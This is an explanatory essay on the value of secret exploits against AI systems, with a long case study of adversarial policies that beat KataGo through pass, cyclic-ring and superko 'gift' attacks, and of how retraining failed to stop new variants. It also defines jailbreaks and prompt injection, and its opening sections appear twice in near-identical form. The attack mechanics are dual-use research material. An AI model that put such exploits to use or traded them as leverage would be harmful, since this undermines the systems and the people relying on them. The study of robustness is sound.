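# Exploits against AI systems whose value depends on staying secret

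## Exploits, patches and why secrecy can matter

An exploit is a method that uses a weakness in a system to make the system fail. It can give its holder an advantage over whoever depends on the system, but often only until the other side finds and fixes the weakness. For example, if an army knows of a flaw in the enemy's radar, and the enemy learns of the flaw and can repair it in a week, the army loses its advantage after that week. Tanks, by comparison, are worth roughly as much after the enemy has seen them as before, because the enemy still has to face them even if it starts work on better anti-tank guns.

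By 1942, during the Second World War, British researchers knew that strips of aluminium, cut to half the wavelength of a German radar and dropped from aircraft, would swamp the radar with false echoes. They called the trick Window. British commanders held it back until July 1943, largely for fear that the Luftwaffe would copy it and use it over Britain. German scientists already knew the principle and had kept quiet about it for the same reason. On the first night Window was used, over Hamburg, German searchlights and night fighters could not find the bomber stream, and the British lost 12 of 791 aircraft. The Germans then sent up single-seat fighters that looked for bombers by the light of the fires, and added equipment to their radars to counter the strips. In October they dropped strips of their own.

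*Conceal or Reveal?*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2020), describes the dilemma that such secret capabilities create in peacetime. A state gets no political benefit from a capability its rival doesn't know about, but revealing it invites countermeasures.

AI systems have weaknesses too, and people who find them face a similar choice. How hard that choice is depends on how useful an exploit remains once the other side knows about it.

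### The terms

A *weakness* is a flaw that makes a system fail on certain inputs or in certain situations. Security specialists usually call this a "vulnerability", which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines similarly, as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. An *exploit* is a worked-out method for using a weakness to produce a failure the attacker wants. One weakness can support many exploits, so blocking an exploit does not always remove the weakness. A *patch* is any change that stops an exploit from working, such as new code, retraining or an added filter. *Disclosure* means letting others learn of an exploit. Someone who uses an exploit where others can watch has disclosed at least part of it, even without writing a report.

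Three kinds of attack on AI systems come up again and again.

An *adversarial policy* is a game-playing strategy trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well in general. Researchers train it against a fixed copy of that opponent, which they call the victim. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes one that beats superhuman Go programs.

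A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, it might get a chatbot to answer a dangerous question that its developer trained it to refuse. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user.

*Prompt injection* here means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. NIST uses the term more broadly and calls this form "indirect". The attacker does not need direct access to the system, and the user may not know that an attack is happening.

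### The life of an exploit

An exploit begins with two steps that are easy to confuse. Someone notices a weakness, and someone, perhaps the same person, turns it into a method that reliably makes the system fail.

The holder of a secret exploit can lose it without doing anything, because someone else may find the same weakness or the system's owner may accidentally remove it during an unrelated change. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND researcher Lillian Ablon studied how long such secrets last in ordinary software. Her data came from one anonymous research group's stock, collected between 2002 and 2016. The average life was 6.9 years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, but a quarter of the weaknesses lasted less than eighteen months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. I would not apply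 those figures to the present. The security firm Searchlight Cyber expects AI to keep enabling more people to find such bugs, and to find them faster, and each new searcher makes a weakness less likely to stay secret.

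## Exploits, patches and why secrecy can matter

An exploit is a method that uses a weakness in a system to make the system fail. It can give its holder an advantage over whoever depends on the system, but the advantage is often temporary. An army's tanks are about as useful after the enemy has seen them as before, because even if the enemy starts work on better anti-tank guns, it still has to face the tanks in the meantime. But a flaw the army has found in the enemy's radar is useful only until the enemy learns of it and repairs the radar, which might take just a week.

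One real case is Window, a British method of jamming German radar in the Second World War. By 1942 British researchers knew that strips of aluminium, cut to half the wavelength of a German radar and dropped from aircraft, would swamp the radar with false echoes. British commanders held Window back until July 1943, largely because they feared the Luftwaffe would copy it and use it over Britain. German scientists already knew the principle and had held back for the same reason. On the first night the British used Window, over Hamburg, German night fighters could not find the bomber stream, and the British lost 12 of 791 aircraft. The Germans then sent up single-seat fighters that could hunt by the light of the fires, and added equipment to their radars to counter the strips. In October they dropped strips of their own.

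*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes the dilemma that such secret capabilities create in peacetime. A state that reveals a capability invites countermeasures, but it gets no political benefit from one its rival doesn't know about.

People who find weaknesses in AI systems face a similar choice. How hard it is depends on how much an exploit is still worth once the other side knows about it.

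### The terms

A *weakness* is a flaw that makes a system fail on certain inputs or in certain situations. Security specialists usually call this a "vulnerability", which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in much the same way, as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. An *exploit* is a worked-out method of using a weakness to produce a failure the attacker wants. One weakness can support many exploits, so stopping an exploit does not always remove the weakness. A *patch* is any change that stops an exploit from working, such as new code, retraining or an added filter. *Disclosure* means letting others learn of an exploit, whether by reporting it or by using it where others can watch, which reveals at least part of it.

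An *adversarial policy* is a game-playing strategy that researchers train to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, rather than to play well in general. They train it against a fixed copy of the victim. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a project page by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes one that beats superhuman Go programs.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. For example, a jailbreak can get a chatbot to answer a dangerous question that its developer trained it to refuse. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user.

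In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. (NIST uses the term more broadly and calls this form "indirect".) The attacker does not need to talk to the model, and the user may not know that an attack is under way.

### The life of an exploit

An exploit begins with two tasks that are easy to confuse. Someone notices a weakness, and someone, perhaps the same person, turns it into a method that reliably causes the failure.

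The holder of a secret exploit can lose it without doing anything, because another person may find the same weakness or the system's owner may accidentally remove it while making an unrelated change. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND researcher Lillian Ablon studied how long such secrets last in ordinary software, using data from one anonymous research group covering 2002 to 2016. The average life was 6.9 years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, but a quarter of the weaknesses did not survive eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Those figures are probably a poor guide to the present. The security firm Searchlight Cyber expects AI to keep enabling more people to find such bugs, and to find them faster, and each new searcher makes a secret more likely to get out.

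The holder may eventually use the exploit or disclose it. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) distinguishes several disclosure practices for software. In direct disclosure the finder deals privately with the vendor, while in full disclosure the finder publishes the details, sometimes without warning the vendor. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which an intermediary helps the two sides work together and the vendor gets a fixed period to prepare a patch before the details are published.

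A holder who uses the exploit instead is betting on how long the target will take to notice. Use does not end secrecy by itself, because somebody on the other side has to see the failure, recognise it as an attack and work out what caused it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, recount an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 weaknesses that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had run for 312 days on average, and the longest for 30 months.

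Developers sometimes release a patch only after attacks have begun. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked at 3,758 software weaknesses with public evidence of attacks, and found 59 for which the evidence of a patch clearly came after the evidence of an attack. The median gap was 7.6 days, and the longest was 489. These gaps are rough, because most of the attack dates record when a public catalogue listed the weakness, and the attacks must have started earlier. They also don't include the time users take to install a patch, which varies a good deal between AI systems. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can protect every user with one change, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

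After the patch, attackers try to get round it. An *adaptive attack* is one designed against a specific defence that is already in place. If it succeeds, the cycle starts again with a new secret.

### Who learns what

"Revealing" an exploit can mean at least three things, and they do quite different things to its value.

The target may learn only that some exploit exists. In October 2026 news leaked of PHP2Shell, an exploit that let an attacker with no account run code on web servers that use the programming language PHP. For about a day site owners had little but screenshots to go on. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, reports that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed in order to respond. They repeatedly presented one configuration setting as the fix and did not mention the real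 stopgap. Such a target can take blunt precautions, such as switching the system off, and it knows that a search is worth the money. But the exploit still works. If the holder wants to make a threat, this sort of revelation may even make the exploit more valuable, because the target has to believe the exploit exists for the threat to work.

Once the target learns how the exploit works, it has the information it needs to write a patch and can test the patch against the real attack. If the holder tells only the target, nobody else gains the ability to use the exploit, and its value depends almost entirely on how good the patch is.

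Third parties may also learn how the exploit works, and then attacks usually increase at first. A study by Bilge and Dumitraş, recounted by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found that the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. The original holder still has a working exploit until the target is patched, but is no longer the only one who has it. This defeats some purposes, such as offering to keep quiet in return for a concession, because strangers can now cause the same failure.

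Third parties can also turn the exploit on its inventor, as the British feared with Window. The same risk applies to AI because, as NIST notes, some attacks work on models other than the one on which the attacker found them. A holder that publishes an exploit may therefore expose its own systems to attack if they run a similar model.

In practice it is hard to tell the people defending a system about a flaw without telling everyone, because a patch describes the flaw fairly well to anyone who can compare the old code with the new. On 17 July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a program that runs websites, released a patch for a critical flaw. Searchlight Cyber published an advisory that day and deliberately left out the technical detail, to give site owners time to update before attackers could work backwards from the fix. This gave them very little time. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026)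 dates the first suspicious probing to 23:29 UTC the same day and the first clear attempt at an attack to thirteen minutes later. Over the next two days researchers were reverse engineering the patch.

PHP2Shell followed a similar course, except that the first attempts came before the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) puts them four days before the patch and the start of mass activity shortly after it.

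Fixes to a hosted AI model reveal less than published software patches do, because the developer can change the model or its filters without publishing the change. Outsiders then have to infer what changed from which prompts stop working.

### When the value vanishes

Disclosure wipes out the whole value of an exploit only if four conditions hold together:

- the target can identify the cause of the failure;
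- the target can repair it;
- the repair is in place before the holder uses the exploit;
- the repair also stops close variants.

If any of these fails, the holder keeps something, and how much depends on which one fails and how badly.

In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the cause of a crash by tracing it to particular lines of code. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from a vast number of learned numbers, so a developer may have a complete record of a failure without knowing why it happened. The developer can still retrain the network on examples of the failure or filter inputs that resemble them. But such a patch covers only what the examples have in common, which may not be the underlying weakness.

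Knowing the cause does not guarantee a repair either. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of PHP maintainers knew of the issue before it became public. A patch eventually fixed that bug, but some weaknesses lie deeper in the design. NIST traces many of the security problems in applications built on language models to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. That weakness is public, but knowing about it is not enough for a developer to remove it while keeping the model useful.

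How much a patch hurts an exploit's holder depends on how long the holder needs the exploit to work. If one success is enough, as in a single theft or decisive raid, a patch the next morning takes nothing away, but the same patch removes nearly all the exploit's value for a holder who needs it to work every week for a year. Bargaining is difficult because the exploit has to stay usable for as long as the talks last, and the target has every reason to spend that time looking for it.

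AI systems seem most likely to fail the condition about variants. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack was quick and easy, but new variants beat all three defences they tested. An exploit can therefore stop working while the knowledge behind it stays valuable, because its holder, like anyone who has read about it, knows roughly where to look for new variants.

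### Private information and the bargaining range

Suppose two parties could either fight over a dispute or settle it. Both would lose something by fighting, whoever wins, so there are usually some settlements that give each side more than it expects to get from a fight after subtracting its losses. These settlements make up the *bargaining range*. If both sides agree about how the fight would go, they ought to be able to find a deal in that range.

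But the parties may not agree, and this is the starting point of the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war. *Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of a country that thinks its neighbour will probably give in without much of a fight. Attacking can then be a sensible gamble, even though it will sometimes lead to a war that leaves both countries worse off than a deal would have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so better AI may not fix them by default.

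Because a secret exploit is private information, the target overrates its own position and offers too little in bargaining. The holder expects to do well in a fight and rejects the offer. If the secret were a tank force, the holder could correct the target's mistake by parading it, but a convincing demonstration of an exploit may also show the target how to patch it. Clifton describes a similar problem for a state that would gladly prove its strength but may find it difficult to do so without exposing a secret military technology.

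Revealing a capability can still be better than keeping it secret. Green and Long find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it effectively. For an exploit, the equivalent conditions would be having a second one in reserve or having good reason to think that the target cannot patch against the first.

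## How a weak player beats superhuman Go programs

Go is good for measuring what an exploit is worth because every game has a clear result and researchers can repeat an attack thousands of times. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies that beat KataGo in almost every game, although a novice can beat those policies. After they published the attack, others tried it on other programs.

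### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Once placed, stones don't move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. Stones that are still on the board but can no longer avoid capture are "dead".

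A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its own stones plus the empty points it surrounds. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them, but a match between programs needs rules that a computer can apply without this agreement. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which remove a stone only if it could not survive even when the opponent stopped defending. These rules also give an empty area to a player only if no enemy stone borders it. If a few hopeless black stones remain inside a large white area, White can therefore lose all the empty points around them.

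### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. It learned this from tens of millions of games KataGo played against itself.

The search looks ahead from the current position and adds one new position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. On KataGo's own turns, it follows the move c with the highest value of

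V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already examined after move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of positions examined so far from the current point in the tree, N(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network recommends but the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same formula from the opponent's side, looking for the reply that is worst for KataGo. When the search budget runs out, KataGo usually plays the move it examined most.

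The number of visits is how many positions the program can search per move. With no search at all, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman somewhere above 128 visits. But every step of the search relies on the same network. If the network badly misjudges some type of position, the search may not reveal the mistake until it looks far enough ahead to reach the damage.

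### Training the adversary

The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves it would make, but they could not see its weights, the learned numbers inside it. The copy they attacked was frozen, so it did not learn from its losses.

A Go program normally trains by playing against itself. The adversary played against KataGo instead and learned only from its own moves. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer for a general audience, points out that learning from KataGo's moves as well would just have made the adversary a copy of KataGo.

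The researchers also changed the adversary's search. On the adversary's turns, it worked much like KataGo's search but used the adversary's network, while on KataGo's turns it drew a move from KataGo's network. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply well, whereas this one predicted KataGo's likely reply, even if it was a blunder. Because the prediction left out KataGo's own search, it underestimated KataGo's strength. A more accurate version ran a full search for KataGo at each of its turns, but that took too much computing power for general use.

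An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and have no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network, they raised that network's visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move, while the adversary used only 600.

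### The pass attack

The first adversary took a corner of the board and let KataGo have the rest. It then put a few weak stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed too, which ended the game. Because those stones were still on the board, most of KataGo's area didn't count toward its score. The adversary won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

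Several people in an online discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality and would have won under the rules humans use. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had also trained under the computer rules. That limited point seems right, because KataGo's network misjudged the game it was actually playing. In a sample of 250 games, it put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three.

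The critics had a stronger point about the attack's practical importance, since a small amount of search stops it. The abstract of the first paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo using enough search to be nearly superhuman. The team later repeated its tests with settings closer to real matches, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack works only up to around 8 visits. The adversary won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, even though it was simulating KataGo's search exactly.

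The researchers also wrote a patch, a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But the patch prevented KataGo from passing even when it should, in standoffs where whoever moves first loses their stones. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

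### The cyclic attack

When the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, they found a much more serious exploit. It usually goes like this:

1. The adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo dominates.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary loosely surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
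4. The adversary fills the ring's liberties and captures it, which is normally enough to win the game.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 188 with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

The attack works whether or not KataGo has the patch. The table shows results for the unpatched program from the paper and *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

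| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 (superhuman) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, but they are enough to rule out search as a practical defence. At 10 million visits, KataGo can need more than an hour for a single move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each from the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

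Training this adversary took about 2,200 days of work on one standard graphics processor. The team estimates that training KataGo took at least 15,900 such days, so the attack used at most 14% as much computing power. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests a cause in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from points next to it. To count the liberties of a long group, the network probably passes a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the total can keep going round and count the same liberties repeatedly, which makes a group that is about to die look very safe. A correct method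 would be harder to learn, and KataGo's games against itself rarely required one. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings come up in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He had edited some of the positions to break the ring without changing the rest of the fight, and KataGo stopped making the mistake. But convolution probably doesn't fully explain the mistake. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers later built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that isn't restricted to neighbouring points in this way, and the original attack still worked on it. The rarity of rings in training may matter more than the type of network.

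### Why a novice can beat the adversary

The adversaries are bad at Go. FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project, reports in *Human games* that Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on a Go server for a month, where it earned roughly a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games.

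The adversary was trained only to beat KataGo, so a terrible move did it no harm if KataGo never punished it. The cyclic attack involves giving KataGo a huge lead early, but a human takes that lead and then defends the ring. The adversary was at a disadvantage in its games against Wang because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of his. FAR AI doubts that better predictions would have changed the result, since the adversary often does poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

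Rating systems such as Elo, used in chess and Go, give each player a single number and predict results from the difference. That works well when skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Skill isn't transitive here, because Wang beats the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, but Wang would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. KataGo's rating shows how well it does against opponents that try to play good Go, but is of very little use for predicting how it will do against an opponent trained only to beat it. An attacker may therefore be much weaker than its target in general and still have an exploit that works nearly every time.

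In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had already found something similar in simulated sports. In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker. They trained a blocker against a runner that was no longer learning, using less than 3% of the training steps the runner had needed. This blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground while the runner fell over, and it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, which showed that the blocker had been winning because of what the runner could see of it.

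### Other programs and human players

The team next tried the cyclic adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 rollouts, a similar measure of search. These rates are low but remarkable for such a weak player. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the team notes that someone who beat the top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would be among the world's best 250 players.

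The weakness is also more common than those win rates suggest. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly. A video the researchers cite shows two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, making the same mistake. The adversary probably did worse against other programs because it had learned sequences of moves that work against KataGo in particular. Another program may choose a different move that is about equally good and break up the ring by chance.

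A person who understands the idea can adapt to that. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. FAR AI reports that he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. In the fifteenth he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone.

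Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary won 6.1% of its games, but against a Leela Zero that could search about ten times as much, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the general idea of the attack seems to have carried over to a new target better than the trained adversary did.

A strong player can learn the exploit from game records, so it is hard to use in public without giving it away. Some exploits are harder to copy. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news summary of the first version of the work, reports that the novice who beat the pass adversary could not beat KataGo with the adversary's strategy. He was a much weaker player than Pelrine, though, which may partly explain the difference.

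Other players soon reproduced the cyclic attack against KataGo and used it to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The researchers had trained the attack only against KataGo, and they needed its network's outputs to do so. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a system that anyone can download before attacking a similar private one.

A patch for one program doesn't carry over to others as the attack does. Wu began retraining KataGo against the attack in December 2022, but researchers later found new versions of the attack that beat the retrained program. Even a complete fix for KataGo would not have protected Leela Zero, whose final network dates from February 2021.

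## What happened when Go programs were trained against the attack

In December 2022 Wu began patching KataGo against the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested his patch and two of their own in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). All three worked well against the original adversary but failed against a retrained one.

Win rates here are hard to interpret without the number of visits KataGo had per move, because more search makes all of these attacks harder. The adversaries again had 600 visits per move. The compute needed for an attack matters too. Tseng and colleagues report an adversary's training compute as a share of its victim's, counting all the compute used to train both, including any older adversary from which the new one started. By that measure, the original adversary took about 10% as much compute as its victim, the June 2022 network. The earlier figure of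 at most 14% used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.

### Practice with rings

Because large rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, Wu started a few of its training games from positions he had written by hand, with a ring already on the board. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. After two months, he wrote in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

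The original adversary soon began losing most of its games. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project site, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games. Training that adversary had taken about 9% as much compute as training the new network.

The researchers then trained the same adversary further against the patched network. It won 47% of 400 games when the network used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000. In total, the adversary's training took 13% as much compute as its victim's. It still captured rings, but it now built them around the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

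The researchers kept retraining the adversary through the second half of 2023, switching to newer KataGo networks as Wu's project released them. The final version won 65% of games against the December 2023 network playing at 4,096 visits, even though that network had trained on rings for a full year. When the network played at 65,536 visits, the adversary won 27%. It again used 13% as much computing power as the victim.

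The rise from 47% to 65% doesn't show that the extra practice made KataGo worse, since the new adversary had trained for longer and attacked a different type of network. One sign that the patch had an effect is that this adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had won with a variety of shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it settled on a narrow version of the attack because fewer versions still worked.

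### The gift attack

To look for other weaknesses, the researchers took an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It found a new kind of exploit, which they named the gift attack.

The exploit relies on superko, a rule that prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position. It works like this:

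1. The adversary has a group inside KataGo's territory that is dead, so KataGo can ignore it.
2. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, in a place where the adversary can capture both.
3. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one.
4. KataGo would like to capture that one stone in return, but doing so would recreate the position from before the gift, so superko forbids it.
5. The adversary uses its next turn there to make the dead group safe.

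*Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's account for general readers, calls the gift inexplicable. The gift is odd because KataGo had trained under superko, its network's input marks moves that the rule forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even without the rule.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project site, describes one game in which KataGo had 512 visits. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344, the gift brought a whole group back to life. KataGo still seemed ahead, but at move 366 it did the same thing on the other side of the board and lost by 10.5 points.

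The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits and took 6% as much compute to train as its victim. Its win rate falls sharply above about 1,024 visits because the punishment always comes a few moves after the gift, where a moderately longer search finds it. In a cyclic attack, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so those attacks remain more effective as search increases.

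The gift attack is also hard to copy. Pelrine, who had copied the original cyclic attack by hand, managed a gift attack when KataGo had one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't play the gift move. Tseng and colleagues think KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the move highly but too little to see what follows, and that a trained adversary can strike this balance more precisely than a person can. Using this exploit in public would reveal the idea, but a spectator would struggle to use it against a program searching at full strength.

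### Disclosure and the next attack

The researchers told Wu about both new attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% over 200 games. The two adversaries took about 11% and 4% as much compute to train as the May network. This patch worked faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps to have a large effect.

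KataGo had been training with rings throughout 2023, yet the cyclic adversary beat every network of the December type that the researchers tried, going back to March 2023. The exploit stopped working only after Wu added positions from the adversary's own games to the training, which required specific knowledge of the exploit.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. It builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits per move and 56% when the victim used 65,536. Training it cost 9% as much as training the victim, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money.

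| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's cost as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 512 | 91% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
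| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The December network was more vulnerable than the earlier adversary's 27% win rate suggested. The large-ring adversary won 35% of games against it at 65,536 visits, using 11% as much training compute as the network. The earlier adversary, though trained against the December network, had settled on a mediocre version of the attack. The table is therefore weak evidence that KataGo became more vulnerable between December and May. All of these win rates are best read as minimums, since a better attacker may exist.

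*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives a higher headline figure. Its introduction says that retraining raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. It doesn't give the number of visits there. The same sentence in the 2024 version has 91%, which matches the cyclic result against the December network at 512 visits. The 8% matches the large-ring adversary if one counts only its retraining from the original adversary and only KataGo's training since the patch began. So the 92% is most likely that adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network at about 512 visits. KataGo is already superhuman at that setting, but it searches 128 times as many positions in the test that gave 56%.

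### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patch could teach KataGo only about attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by training both sides in turn. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and went through two steps nine times:

- **Defence.** KataGo trains until it stops improving against the latest adversary. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, so that it doesn't forget ordinary Go.
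- **Attack.** The researchers freeze the improved KataGo and train the adversary further against it, usually starting with KataGo at very few visits and raising the number as the adversary improves.

KataGo quickly learned to beat the current adversary in each round, reaching a win rate above 95% at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play terrible Go. All nine defence steps together took 282 processor-days (a processor-day is a day's work by one standard graphics processor), while the attack steps took 5,114. Once the defender has a copy of an exploit, patching it takes a small fraction of the computation needed to find the next one.

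Given at least 16 visits, each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, because it was still training against the old attacks. KataGo trains on samples from a large store of recent games, and the defence steps were so short that games from every earlier round were still in the store. The researchers hadn't planned this, but it probably helped a good deal.

The adversaries trained for much longer, so their old games dropped out of the store of games within a single round. They could still beat older versions of KataGo, so attacks developed against the newest version may well work on a copy downloaded a year ago.

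The final KataGo had never met the ninth adversary, which won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary had cost 26% as much as its victim. (The 2025 introduction gives 90% for it, again without the visits.)

A real attacker, though, would probably not have followed the whole contest, so the researchers trained a new attack program without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. It started from the same early copy that had led to the gift attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of its victim's computing power.

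The new adversary's attack is still cyclic but looks quite different on the board. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in "atari", meaning KataGo could capture them on its next move. Meanwhile, it gets KataGo to build a ring held together partly by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them that are normally a very safe connection. Finally, it threatens to cut one of these joints. KataGo defends the joint, which fills its own last liberty, and the adversary captures the entire ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the stones in atari.

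At 4,096 visits this adversary won only 4% of its games. A second newcomer, which started from the finished original adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096, using 9% as much computing power as the victim. So the nine rounds made KataGo hard for newcomers to beat at high visits, but not safe there, since the ninth adversary won 42%. It is also unclear whether the newcomers had reached their limit, because the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

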